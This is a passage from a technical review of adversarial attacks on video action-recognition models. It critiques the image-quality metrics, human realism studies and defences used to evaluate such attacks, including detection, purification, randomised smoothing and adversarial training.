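The flickering clip has the best PSNR and SSIM, though it may be the most unpleasant to watch. The third change could be unnoticeable on a wall and look absurd on a face, but all three scores would be the same either way.

Because LPIPS compares network features instead of pixels, it is less sensitive than PSNR to small changes in detail. However, adversarial perturbations are designed to disturb such features. Noise that people can't see may therefore raise LPIPS, while an attack that includes LPIPS in its objective may produce changes that LPIPS doesn't detect. Applying a new style also deliberately changes textures, which raises LPIPS even if the result looks natural.

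The Fréchet inception distance (FID) compares two whole collections of images instead of pairs. If m and m′ are the mean features of the two collections, and S and S′ their covariance matrices, then

FID = ‖m − m′‖² + Tr( S + S′ − 2(SS′)^½ )

FID can miss a few badly distorted frames among thousands of good ones, and it doesn't measure whether each altered frame still shows the same scene as its original. For example, swapping every frame with another in the collection would give an FID of zero, the best possible score.

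VMAF, which Netflix developed, predicts how viewers would rate the quality of a compressed video compared with its source. Changes in tone can raise the score. Slides by MSU Video Lab report that CLAHE, a filter that strengthens local contrast, increased VMAF by about 50 on average. A restyled video with stronger contrast could therefore score well even if it looked odd. VMAF is also calculated from brightness, so a wrong hue may not lower the score.

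No-reference scores such as NIMA rate frames without comparing them to the original, which makes them attractive for unrestricted attacks, since viewers may never see the unaltered video either. But high scores mostly reflect sharpness and pleasing composition. ReToMe-VA's frames scored higher than the unaltered ones, although the attack is unlikely to have made them more authentic. Adversarial perturbations can also distort the scores these models give, as *Vulnerabilities in Video Quality Assessment Models* (2023) describes.

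### Scores for smoothness

As papers normally use them, all of these measures except VMAF treat frames separately, so they capture little of any flicker. VBench's flickering score measures it, but ordinary movement also lowers the score from the 100% that a frozen video would get. The motionless grey clip that flickers by 8/255 scores 93.7%, almost the same as the 93.76% for ReToMe-VA, whose clips show people in motion.

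VBench's subject and background consistency scores compare network features across frames, so movement affects them less. But they also drop when the content really changes, such as when a person turns round or the video cuts to another camera.

Optical-flow warping error, the kind of measure that Gao and colleagues also applied to the colour attacks, removes most of the movement before comparing frames:

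E = Σ m · ‖x′ₜ₊₁ − W(x′ₜ)‖² / Σ m

W shifts frame t along the estimated motion, and m is 1 where a surface is visible in both frames and 0 where something hides it. The error's reliability depends on the motion estimate. Strong flicker can distort that estimate, so it is safer to calculate it from the original clip. Lamps, shadows and reflections produce some error even in unaltered video.

Researchers can correct for much of this by also scoring the original clips and reporting the difference. However, no smoothness measure detects a mistake that stays constant from frame to frame. For example, a face that is the same green throughout the clip would have almost no warping error.

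### Asking people whether images look real

SCOOTER replaces these scores with a standard test on people. Fazlija and colleagues recruited participants through Prolific, an online service for paid studies, and accepted only people who reported fluent English and normal colour vision. Participants then had to correctly identify the digits in five colour-vision plates and pick the edited picture in at least five of six pairs.

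Each participant who passed rated 106 images from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real"). Fifty were unaltered, 50 came from one attack, and six were attention checks. Three of the checks showed obvious damage, and the other three contained a written instruction to choose a certain answer. Ratings from anyone who failed two or more checks were excluded. In the study of SAE, 74 of the 128 people invited supplied usable ratings.

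Fazlija and colleagues chose the sample size by simulation. They repeatedly drew groups of 50 participants from their first three studies and found that the average ratings barely changed. Even in the most extreme groups, the average rating of the real images was less than 0.2 points from the overall average, so they set 0.2 as the largest difference that still counts as equivalent. Because this margin is based on how much ratings vary by chance, it doesn't establish how large a difference matters to viewers.

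The statistical test assumes that real and altered images differ by more than 0.2 points. An attack passes only if the results rule out a difference that large in either direction, whether the altered images look less real or more real. It therefore can't pass just because the study was too small to detect a difference, as could happen in StyleFool's user study.

For example, suppose the measured difference is 0.1 with a standard error of 0.1 (invented figures). An ordinary test finds no significant difference. The equivalence test in effect requires the 90% interval to lie between −0.2 and 0.2. Here the interval runs from about −0.06 to 0.26, so equivalence is not shown. With a standard error of 0.05, it runs from about 0.02 to 0.18, and the attack passes the equivalence test. The actual analysis uses a model that also accounts for differences between participants and between images.

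Fazlija and colleagues tested three colour attacks and three diffusion attacks in six studies with 346 participants in total. A seventh study, with 50 more participants, tested GA-DMI-FSA, an unrestricted attack that relies on transfer.

| Attack | Success against the classifier | Altered images | Real images | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NCF | 92.2% | −1.69 | 1.03 | 2.72 |
| cAdv | 30.8% | −1.67 | 0.92 | 2.59 |
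| DiffAttack | 45.2% | −1.39 | 1.00 | 2.39 |
| SAE | 14.2% | −1.06 | 0.92 | 1.98 |
| ACA | 42.8% | −1.16 | 0.72 | 1.87 |
| AdvPP | 8.1% | −0.52 | 0.59 | 1.11 |
| GA-DMI-FSA | 3.6% | −0.52 | 0.49 | 1.01 |

All of the attacks fail. Even the smallest difference is five times the margin, so they would still fail if the margin were somewhat looser.

Across these seven attacks, those that succeed more often against the classifier tend to make more noticeable changes, although Fazlija and colleagues conclude that success and noticeability don't correlate. The most successful attack is also the most noticeable, and the two least noticeable attacks are the least successful. The rank correlation between success and the difference in ratings is 0.82, though seven attacks are a small sample. This pattern would be expected if larger changes bring more success, and it is a good reason to compare attacks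 at equal naturalness.

The choice of classifier may have made the attacks look worse. Fazlija and colleagues used a ResNet-50 trained to resist norm-bounded perturbations, and they suggest that attacks may need larger changes to fool it. Subtler changes might fool less robust classifiers. Participants also knew they were looking for edits, which makes the test stricter than casual viewing.

The ratings of real images depend on what else participants see. Real images averaged 1.03 when shown alongside NCF's garishly coloured images, but only 0.59 and 0.49 alongside the subtler images from AdvPP and GA-DMI-FSA. Researchers should therefore compare the differences between real and adversarial ratings instead of the raw ratings, and ideally show images from several attacks to the same people.

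### How well automated scores match people

Fazlija and colleagues also checked 15 measures that compare an altered image with its original. TOPIQ, which uses a neural network, agreed best with human ratings overall. Its rank correlation with those ratings was 0.46 for SAE, 0.27 for DiffAttack, 0.13 for NCF and close to zero for cAdv. SSIM had the lowest correlation for SAE, at 0.07. PSNR had the highest for NCF, but it was only 0.15.

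Measures that compare whole collections did even worse. One of them, a Fréchet distance like FID but with features from a newer network, ranked NCF as the most realistic attack and AdvPP as the least, whereas people rated AdvPP as more realistic than NCF.

Sample size probably explains part of this reversal. Each collection contained only images that had fooled the classifier, about 2,700 for NCF and 240 for AdvPP. FID tends to be too high for small samples, so AdvPP's low success rate may have worsened its quality score. A study of video attacks should calculate FID from the same number of frames for every attack.

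GPT-4o, a commercial model that can answer questions about pictures, gave mixed results as a cheap substitute for human participants. It gave negative ratings to 95% of NCF's images and 89% of SAE's, but to only 61% of ACA's and 29% of AdvPP's. It can screen out obvious failures, but attacks that pass still need to be tested with people.

### What a video study needs in addition

In SCOOTER, participants judge whether an image looks modified, but not what it shows. A study of action recognisers should also have participants name the action, with the original label and the recogniser's wrong label among the options. This would test whether the action is still recognisable, which is an untested assumption in most published video attacks. Different participants should do the two tasks, or the same participants should do them on different clips, because someone looking for edits may watch the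 action less closely.

Participants need to watch moving clips rather than selected frames to notice flicker. Researchers have to fix the playback speed and decide whether people may pause or replay. They also have to ensure the player shows the same file the recogniser receives, because recompression might remove the perturbation or add artefacts. Attention checks should include a clip with obvious flicker. Some rates of flicker can trigger seizures, so studies of flicker attacks must warn participants and exclude anyone at risk.

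Videos take longer to judge than images. SCOOTER's participants spent an average of 6.8 seconds on each image. Watching 106 ten-second Kinetics clips takes nearly 18 minutes, not counting time to answer questions, which is about as long as SCOOTER's whole session. Clips of 16 frames last less than a second and could be looped, but participants might mistake the jump at each repeat for an edit.

Researchers would also need to recalculate the 0.2 margin from ratings of unaltered video. Many YouTube clips already have filters, captions or cuts, and participants may reasonably call them modified. Researchers could remove these clips, as Fazlija and colleagues did with edited ImageNet photographs, or keep them and measure how often participants call them modified.

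A SCOOTER study costs about £215 for images. Testing four attacks at five strengths each would take 20 studies, or about £4,300, and would probably cost more for video.

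## Defences against each kind

A defence never receives the original video, so its designers have to choose some property that distinguishes a perturbation from the rest of the clip, such as being faint, finely detailed or different in every frame. Norm-bounded noise usually has all three properties, but a restyled clip may have none.

Cao and colleagues tested the same defences against StyleFool, an unrestricted attack, and three norm-bounded attacks. The ranges below cover C3D and I3D on UCF-101 and HMDB-51. In every column, a lower figure means the defence did worse.

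| Attack | AdvIT: detection score (AUC) | ComDefend: labels restored | Smoothing: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain NES | 95–99% | 85–95% | 46–52% |
| V-BAD | 93–97% | 76–87% | 45–51% |
| Heuristic | 92–95% | 74–82% | 34–44% |
| StyleFool | 52–58% | 34–53% | 7–13% |

### Checking that neighbouring frames agree

AdvIT flags attacked videos but does not repair them. It estimates the motion between an earlier frame and a target frame, then shifts the earlier frame along that motion to make a "pseudo frame", a prediction of the target. If the classifier's output for the pseudo frame differs a lot from its output for the real one, the video is suspect. For class probabilities p and q, the measure of difference is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

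D = Σ pₖ · log(pₖ / qₖ)

If a two-class classifier assigns probabilities of 90% and 10% to the real frame and 85% and 15% to the pseudo frame, the divergence is about 0.01. If it assigns 20% and 80% to the pseudo frame instead, the divergence is 1.15. Cao and colleagues checked five target frames per video, comparing each with the three frames before it.

AdvIT relies on the perturbation being inconsistent over time. An attack usually computes noise for particular pixels in a particular frame, and the noise loses much of its effect when AdvIT moves it elsewhere. StyleFool's temporal penalty suppresses almost the same inconsistency that AdvIT relies on.

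AUC is the probability that a random attacked video scores higher than a random clean one, so random guessing gives 50%. Cao and colleagues used 50 attacked videos from each dataset. If they compared these with the same number of clean ones, the standard error of an AUC near 50% is about 6 percentage points, so StyleFool's results are hard to tell from chance.

The result is better evidence about smoothness over time than about norms. A norm-bounded attack could also penalise noise that fails to follow the motion. Cao and colleagues suggest adding such a penalty to StyleFool's final search, and expect it to make detection harder but require more queries. Colour attacks that treat each frame separately flicker heavily, so AdvIT might well detect them even though they have no norm limit. The paper reports no experiments on either the motion penalty or AdvIT's detection of these colour attacks.

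Cao and colleagues also tried a detector that other researchers had trained to recognise images made by generative networks. It accepted over 99% of real videos and caught 27% to 29% of StyleFool's adversarial videos. Cao and colleagues count this as a failure, but the low false-alarm rate makes the detector more useful than its detection rate suggests. Its single threshold corresponds to an AUC of about 64%, higher than any of AdvIT's results on StyleFool.

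### Compressing and rebuilding the clip

ComDefend tries to remove the perturbation. One network compresses the video, random noise with a mean of zero is added, and another network rebuilds the video from the result. This works if the perturbation consists of fine detail that compression discards and recognising the action does not depend on that detail. It is not suited to removing a change of colour across a whole wall, which the networks are supposed to keep.

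A defence of this kind succeeds when the classifier gives the rebuilt video its original label. ComDefend restored the label for 74% to 95% of the norm-bounded videos and 34% to 53% of StyleFool's. Cao and colleagues mistakenly describe the rates of around 50% on I3D as close to blind guessing. A random guess among 101 classes is right about 1% of the time.

ComDefend probably removes much of the noise from StyleFool's final search but leaves the style in place. In untargeted attacks, C3D already misclassified more than half of the UCF-101 clips before any noise was added, so removing the noise could restore fewer than half. The observed 36% is consistent with this explanation, although the published results do not separate targeted from untargeted videos. Running ComDefend on the stylised copies would show whether the explanation is correct.

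The paper also doesn't report accuracy on clean videos after ComDefend reconstructs them, so some of the remaining errors under either kind of attack may come from the reconstruction.

### Voting over noisy copies

Randomised smoothing adds Gaussian noise to many copies of the video, classifies each copy and returns the most common label. A small perturbation then has little effect beside the much larger noise. Unlike the other defences in the table, smoothing also comes with a mathematical guarantee. If the most common label has a probability of at least p under the noise, it cannot change for any perturbation with an L-2 norm below

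R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. With σ = 0.25, the value that Cao and colleagues used, a probability of 87.7% gives a radius of 0.25 × 1.16 = 0.29.

This happens to be the highest average radius in their results, which makes it a useful example of how little a certificate can cover. They do not state the size of C3D's frames, but the network normally takes 602,112 values, and their attack budget of 0.05 implies a scale from 0 to 1. On these assumptions, the largest uniform brightness shift inside the certified region is

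0.29 / √602,112 ≈ 0.29 / 776 ≈ 0.00037

One grey level is 1/255, or about 0.0039, so the guarantee covers a shift of about a tenth of a grey level, which is too small for an ordinary 8-bit video file to store. The same radius would allow a change of one grey level in about 5,500 values, less than 1% of the clip.

More confident predictions would not help much. Cao and colleagues classified 10,000 noisy copies of each video. If the guarantee may be wrong 0.1% of the time, the largest possible radius is about 0.80, even when all 10,000 copies get the same label. That radius covers a uniform shift of only a quarter of a grey level. Certifying a uniform shift of 8/255, which has an L-2 norm of 24.3, would take noise with a standard deviation of about 7.6. That is more than seven times the distance from black to white, so no action would be recognisable.

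The certificate never covered StyleFool's videos, although Cao and colleagues write that the attack breaks it easily. Their image-quality scores for targeted attacks on C3D with UCF-101 imply L-2 distances from the originals of roughly 170 for StyleFool's videos and about 30 for V-BAD's. Even the smaller distance is around a hundred times the certified radius. On that network and dataset, smoothing still classified 51% of V-BAD's videos correctly, compared with 66% of clean videos and 13% of StyleFool's. Its partial success against V-BAD comes from the noise drowning out the perturbation, which the certificate does not guarantee.

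Carlini and colleagues write in their guide to testing defences that an attack outside the limits a defence claims to cover does not refute the claim, although it can show that the defence has little practical use.

Smoothing also made the classifiers much less accurate on ordinary video. On UCF-101, C3D's accuracy fell from 84.9% to 66%, and I3D's from 87.6% to 54%. On HMDB-51, accuracy fell by 4 to 7 percentage points.

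### Attackers who know the defence

A weakness of all these comparisons is that Cao and colleagues describe no changes to the norm-bounded attacks for any of the defences. They appear to have made the videos on undefended recognisers and applied the defences afterwards. StyleFool wasn't specially adapted to ComDefend or smoothing either, but its temporal penalty already helped it evade AdvIT.

Carlini and colleagues advise researchers to assume that the attacker knows exactly how the defence works. They consider results against unaware attackers to be "of very limited utility". A defence may stop an existing attack only because nobody designed the attack with that defence in mind.

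*VideoPure* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested a defence that shuffles the frames of a clip before classification. A non-local network with this defence correctly classified 84.1% of attacked UCF-101 videos when the PGD attacker ignored the shuffling. When the attacker took it into account, accuracy fell to 12.9%, 4 percentage points above the undefended network. The temporal translation (TT) attack also reduced accuracy to 12.9%, without being adapted to the defence.

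Gradient attacks often need a workaround, because many defences contain steps that have no usable gradient. Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) runs the real defence P on the video but pretends, when computing the gradient, that P returns its input unchanged:

∇J( f(P(x)) ) with respect to x ≈ ∇J( f(z) ) with respect to z, at z = P(x)

An attacker can approximate the gradients of a cleaning defence by treating the cleaning step as the identity function in the backward pass, because the cleaned video looks much like the input. If the defence is randomised, the attacker can run it many times and average the gradients, a method called expectation over transformation (EOT).

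An attacker who relies on queries may not need BPDA. If a platform cleans every upload before classifying it, every query passes through the cleaning step, so the estimated gradient already accounts for both the cleaning and the classifier. Random defences make the gradient harder to estimate. In targeted attacks, the search that Cao and colleagues used compares videos that differ by noise with a scale of 0.000001, so any randomness in the defence would swamp the difference. The attacker would need larger test changes, more queries or both.

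Adapting the attacks to the defence would probably narrow the gap between the two kinds. Under smoothing, the accuracy of C3D on UCF-101 was 51% against V-BAD and 13% against StyleFool. A better version of V-BAD could therefore lower accuracy by up to 51 points, while a better version of StyleFool could lower it by at most 13. Some of the gap would plausibly remain, since removing noise would not be expected to turn a green wall back into a red one, but how much is unknown.

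### Purifying with a diffusion model

Diffusion purification replaces simple compression with a diffusion model trained on ordinary images or videos. DiffPure, designed for images, adds random noise to the input and then uses the model to remove it. Adding the noise scales any difference between the clean and attacked versions by a factor of √α, where α is the share of the original signal's variance that remains.

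Suppose α is 0.64 and the attack changed one value in the model's compressed picture by 0.1. The difference shrinks to 0.08, while the added noise has a standard deviation of 0.6, so the perturbation is hard to detect. A change of 1.0 shrinks only to 0.8 and remains visible through the noise, especially if many neighbouring values changed in the same way. More noise would hide this change too, but it would also hide the action. Purification therefore relies on the perturbation being weaker than the content the recogniser needs.

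VideoPure, which Jiang and colleagues present as the first diffusion purification method for video, changes the procedure in several ways:

1. It uses a diffusion model trained on video and replaces most of the random noise with noise that the model predicts. Ordinary DDIM inversion would rebuild the adversarial noise along with everything else, so VideoPure predicts the noise for the first frame and applies it to all frames.
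2. During denoising, it pushes the result away from the attacked input while using optical flow to keep neighbouring frames consistent.
3. It classifies seven intermediate versions of the cleaned video and takes a majority vote.

The main tests used norm-bounded perturbations of 4/255. These are the accuracies of the non-local network on 101 UCF-101 videos, all of which it classified correctly without a defence:

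| Defence | No attack | PGD, unaware | PGD with BPDA | EOT with BPDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 8.9% | – | – |
| JPEG compression | 99% | 8.9% | 9.9% | 9.9% |
| DiffPure, random denoising | 94% | 88.2% | 72.3% | 39.6% |
| DiffPure, DDIM denoising | 96% | 85.1% | 41.6% | 13.9% |
| VideoPure | 96% | 94.1% | 100% | 97.0% |

DiffPure loses more than half of its apparent protection when the attacker adapts to its randomness. VideoPure's row looks much better, but its 100% accuracy against an attacker who knows the defence is suspicious. That is higher than its accuracy against an attacker who doesn't know the defence (94.1%) and on unattacked videos (96%), which means the attack is moving videos in the wrong direction.

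The other warning sign is that accuracy against the adaptive attack stays at 100% when the budget grows from 4/255 to 16/255, even though accuracy against the unaware attack falls from 94.1% to 73.3%. Carlini and colleagues list checks that adaptive attacks do better than any others and that a larger budget brings more success. When both checks fail, the defence has probably spoiled the attacker's gradient without removing the perturbations that would fool the recogniser.

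Jiang and colleagues say they intend the voting and extra optimisation to trap the attacker in a local optimum. When they used only the change to the inversion, accuracy under the adaptive attack was 39.6%. The voting and extra optimisation may hinder an attacker who uses PGD with BPDA, but another method could get round them.

An attacker who knows the defence can still use an attack designed without regard to it. The unaware version of temporal translation reduced VideoPure's accuracy to 55.4% on the same network and dataset, so the defence's worst-case accuracy there is no higher. AutoAttack, a stronger set of adaptive attacks, left VideoPure with 73.3% accuracy and DiffPure with 26.7% in a test on 30 videos. VideoPure may therefore be the better of the two, but the 100% figure greatly overstates its robustness.

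Transfer attacks are less affected by these problems because they do not use the defended network's gradient. At a budget of 16/255, average accuracy under a transfer attack was 32.3% with no defence, 48.7% with DiffPure and 50.8% with VideoPure. VideoPure needs 8.5 seconds per video on the graphics card Jiang and colleagues used, compared with 37.8 seconds for the random version of DiffPure. They report no tests against colour, style or diffusion attacks.

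### Visible changes survive purification

Gao and colleagues provide some of the missing evidence. They made adversarial clips on an undefended Slow-50 and measured how well the clips transferred to other recognisers that had a defence. The figures are mean success rates. The undefended rates for SAE, ColorFool and NCF were recalculated from the results for each target.

| Attack | No defence | JPEG | DiffPure |
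|---|---|---|---|
| TT | 41.91% | 31.69% | 12.59% |
| ReColorAdv | 40.25% | 29.84% | 15.69% |
| ReToMe-VA | 54.59% | 52.72% | 40.97% |
| ACA | 37.44% | 29.84% | 36.56% |
| cAdv | 30.69% | 32.00% | 38.09% |
| SAE | 23.25% | 26.34% | 37.31% |
| ColorFool | 18.94% | 21.25% | 33.56% |
| NCF | 20.47% | 21.69% | 32.16% |
| ACE | 7.53% | 10.40% | 20.71% |
| tAdv | 10.81% | 11.28% | 15.72% |

ACA and ReColorAdv have identical entries for JPEG and for a defence that reduces the number of colour levels, but their results for DiffPure differ. One attack's matching entries are probably a copying error.

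DiffPure cut TT's success rate by about 70% and ReColorAdv's by 61%. ReColorAdv usually counts as an unrestricted attack, but its colour changes are fairly small, so the size of the change seems to matter more than the category. DiffPure also cut ReToMe-VA's success rate by a quarter, and ReToMe-VA's lead over ACA shrank from 17 percentage points to 4.

Six attacks succeeded more often with DiffPure than without it. Part of the increase may come from the purification itself, which can damage even clean clips. Gao and colleagues don't report how often the recognisers misclassified unattacked clips after DiffPure. TT's 12.59% suggests a rough ceiling for such errors, assuming that TT's perturbations don't make the purified clips easier to classify.

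The choice of diffusion model can greatly affect how DiffPure performs on clean clips. In tests by Jiang and colleagues, DiffPure preserved the correct label of 94.1% of clean UCF-101 clips with their video model, 86.1% with an image model working directly on pixels, and 49.5% with Stable Diffusion. If Gao and colleagues used an image model frame by frame, errors on 10% or more of their clean clips would be unsurprising. Such errors could explain most of ACE's increase and a good part of SAE's.

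TT was also at a disadvantage because its attacker did not know about DiffPure. In DiffPure's white-box results, adaptation cut accuracy from 88.2% to 39.6%, which suggests that a TT attacker could recover some of the lost success by including purification in the surrogate. The colour attacks could be adapted too, though they have less lost success to recover.

### Simple transformations under a common test

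VCR-Bench, Plinskiy and colleagues' benchmark, lets an adaptive attack query the recogniser with the defence in place. Its published results cover simple transformations of the video. The table shows the share of videos that recognisers still labelled correctly under four attacks. Dividing the published robust accuracy by (1 − attack success rate) gives the accuracy without an attack.

| Defence | No attack (derived) | I-FGSM | MI-FGSM | Korhonen | StAdv |
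|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 5.2% | 7.8% | 9.2% | 67.0% |
| Rotation | 69% | 14.0% | 22.5% | 58.0% | 63.5% |
| Crop and resize | 74% | 9.2% | 16.1% | 56.0% | 71.4% |
| Flip | 74% | 5.5% | 8.5% | 10.9% | 66.6% |
| Frame shuffling | 74% | 5.3% | 8.8% | 24.9% | 67.2% |
| Gaussian blur | 68% | 5.2% | 9.5% | 34.7% | 61.8% |
| Temporal median | 70% | 3.8% | 4.8% | 8.7% | 61.8% |

Rotation works best against I-FGSM, but recognisers still misclassify most of the videos. Shuffling raises accuracy by 0.1 percentage points, consistent with its failure under the adaptive attack by Jiang and colleagues. The temporal median, which combines neighbouring frames to remove brief disturbances, lowers accuracy under every attack in the table.

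The same transformations do far better against the Korhonen attack. Rotation or cropping may disturb its changes to textured regions more than they disturb I-FGSM's evenly spread noise, or the attack may not have been fully adapted to the defences. Plinskiy and colleagues say they report adaptive results where a defence's gradients can be computed or approximated, and mark other results as non-adaptive. Their table has no such marks, so all of its entries may be adaptive, but nothing in the table confirms this.

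Rotation also lowers accuracy on unattacked video by about 5 percentage points. If one upload in 1,000 is adversarial, rotating every video would prevent at most one successful attack per 1,000 uploads and cause about 50 additional errors on ordinary ones. This may be worthwhile if a missed attack is very harmful, but Carlini and colleagues note that even a small loss of accuracy can be unacceptable where attacks are rare and do little harm.

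The published defence table has no results for StyleFool, or for VideoPure, JPEG compression and randomised smoothing, which the software also includes. The adaptive comparison needed to follow up the StyleFool results is therefore still missing.

### Training on attacked videos

Adversarial training changes the recogniser instead of the video. During training, an attack searches for the most damaging perturbation in a permitted set S, and the recogniser learns to give the correct label anyway:

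minimise over the weights: E[ max J(f(x + δ), y) ], for δ in S

For a norm-bounded attack, S is every perturbation within the norm bound, and PGD can search it. With ten PGD steps, each training clip takes about eleven gradient computations instead of one. Jiang and colleagues cite this extra computation as one reason little of the research concerns video. They also list reduced accuracy on clean video as a drawback, but give no figure for the loss.

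Cao and colleagues argue, without testing it, that adversarial training would do little against StyleFool, because restyled videos have a different distribution from norm-bounded ones and an attacker can choose from countless styles. The argument is strong for a recogniser trained only on norm-bounded noise. The SCOOTER study, which used photographs, gives the argument some support. The colour attack NCF fooled a network trained this way on most images, although SAE rarely did.

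The argument is weaker if the defender trains on restyled videos. The defender can take styles from the same kind of ordinary video that StyleFool uses, and doesn't need to include every possible style, just as ordinary training doesn't include every possible kitchen. Time is a more serious obstacle, because at about 25 minutes per video, restyling all of UCF-101 once would take one machine more than seven months. The pre-trained style networks that Cao and colleagues propose for attacking live streams would make restyling faster.

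*Defending Against Multiple and Unforeseen Adversarial Videos* (2020) reports that training on one type of perturbation generally gives weak protection against others. Its proposed remedy, MultiBN, addresses a problem with batch normalisation, in which a network rescales its internal features using averages and variances estimated during training. These statistics can differ considerably between clean videos and different kinds of attacked videos, so a single set may suit none of them well.

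MultiBN gives every normalisation layer several branches. During training, clean videos pass through one branch and each type or family of perturbation passes through its own, while all videos share the rest of the network. A selection module chooses the branch for a new video. The extra branches add few parameters. Attacked videos do not distort the normalisation statistics used for clean ones, which should limit the loss of accuracy as long as the module chooses correctly.

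For an unfamiliar attack, the module has to select an existing branch that fits well enough. A restyled clip might resemble clean video more than it resembles any noisy training example, and would then pass through the branch with the least protection. An adaptive attacker can also target the module itself, because a perturbation that makes it select the wrong branch could undo the benefit of training the right one.
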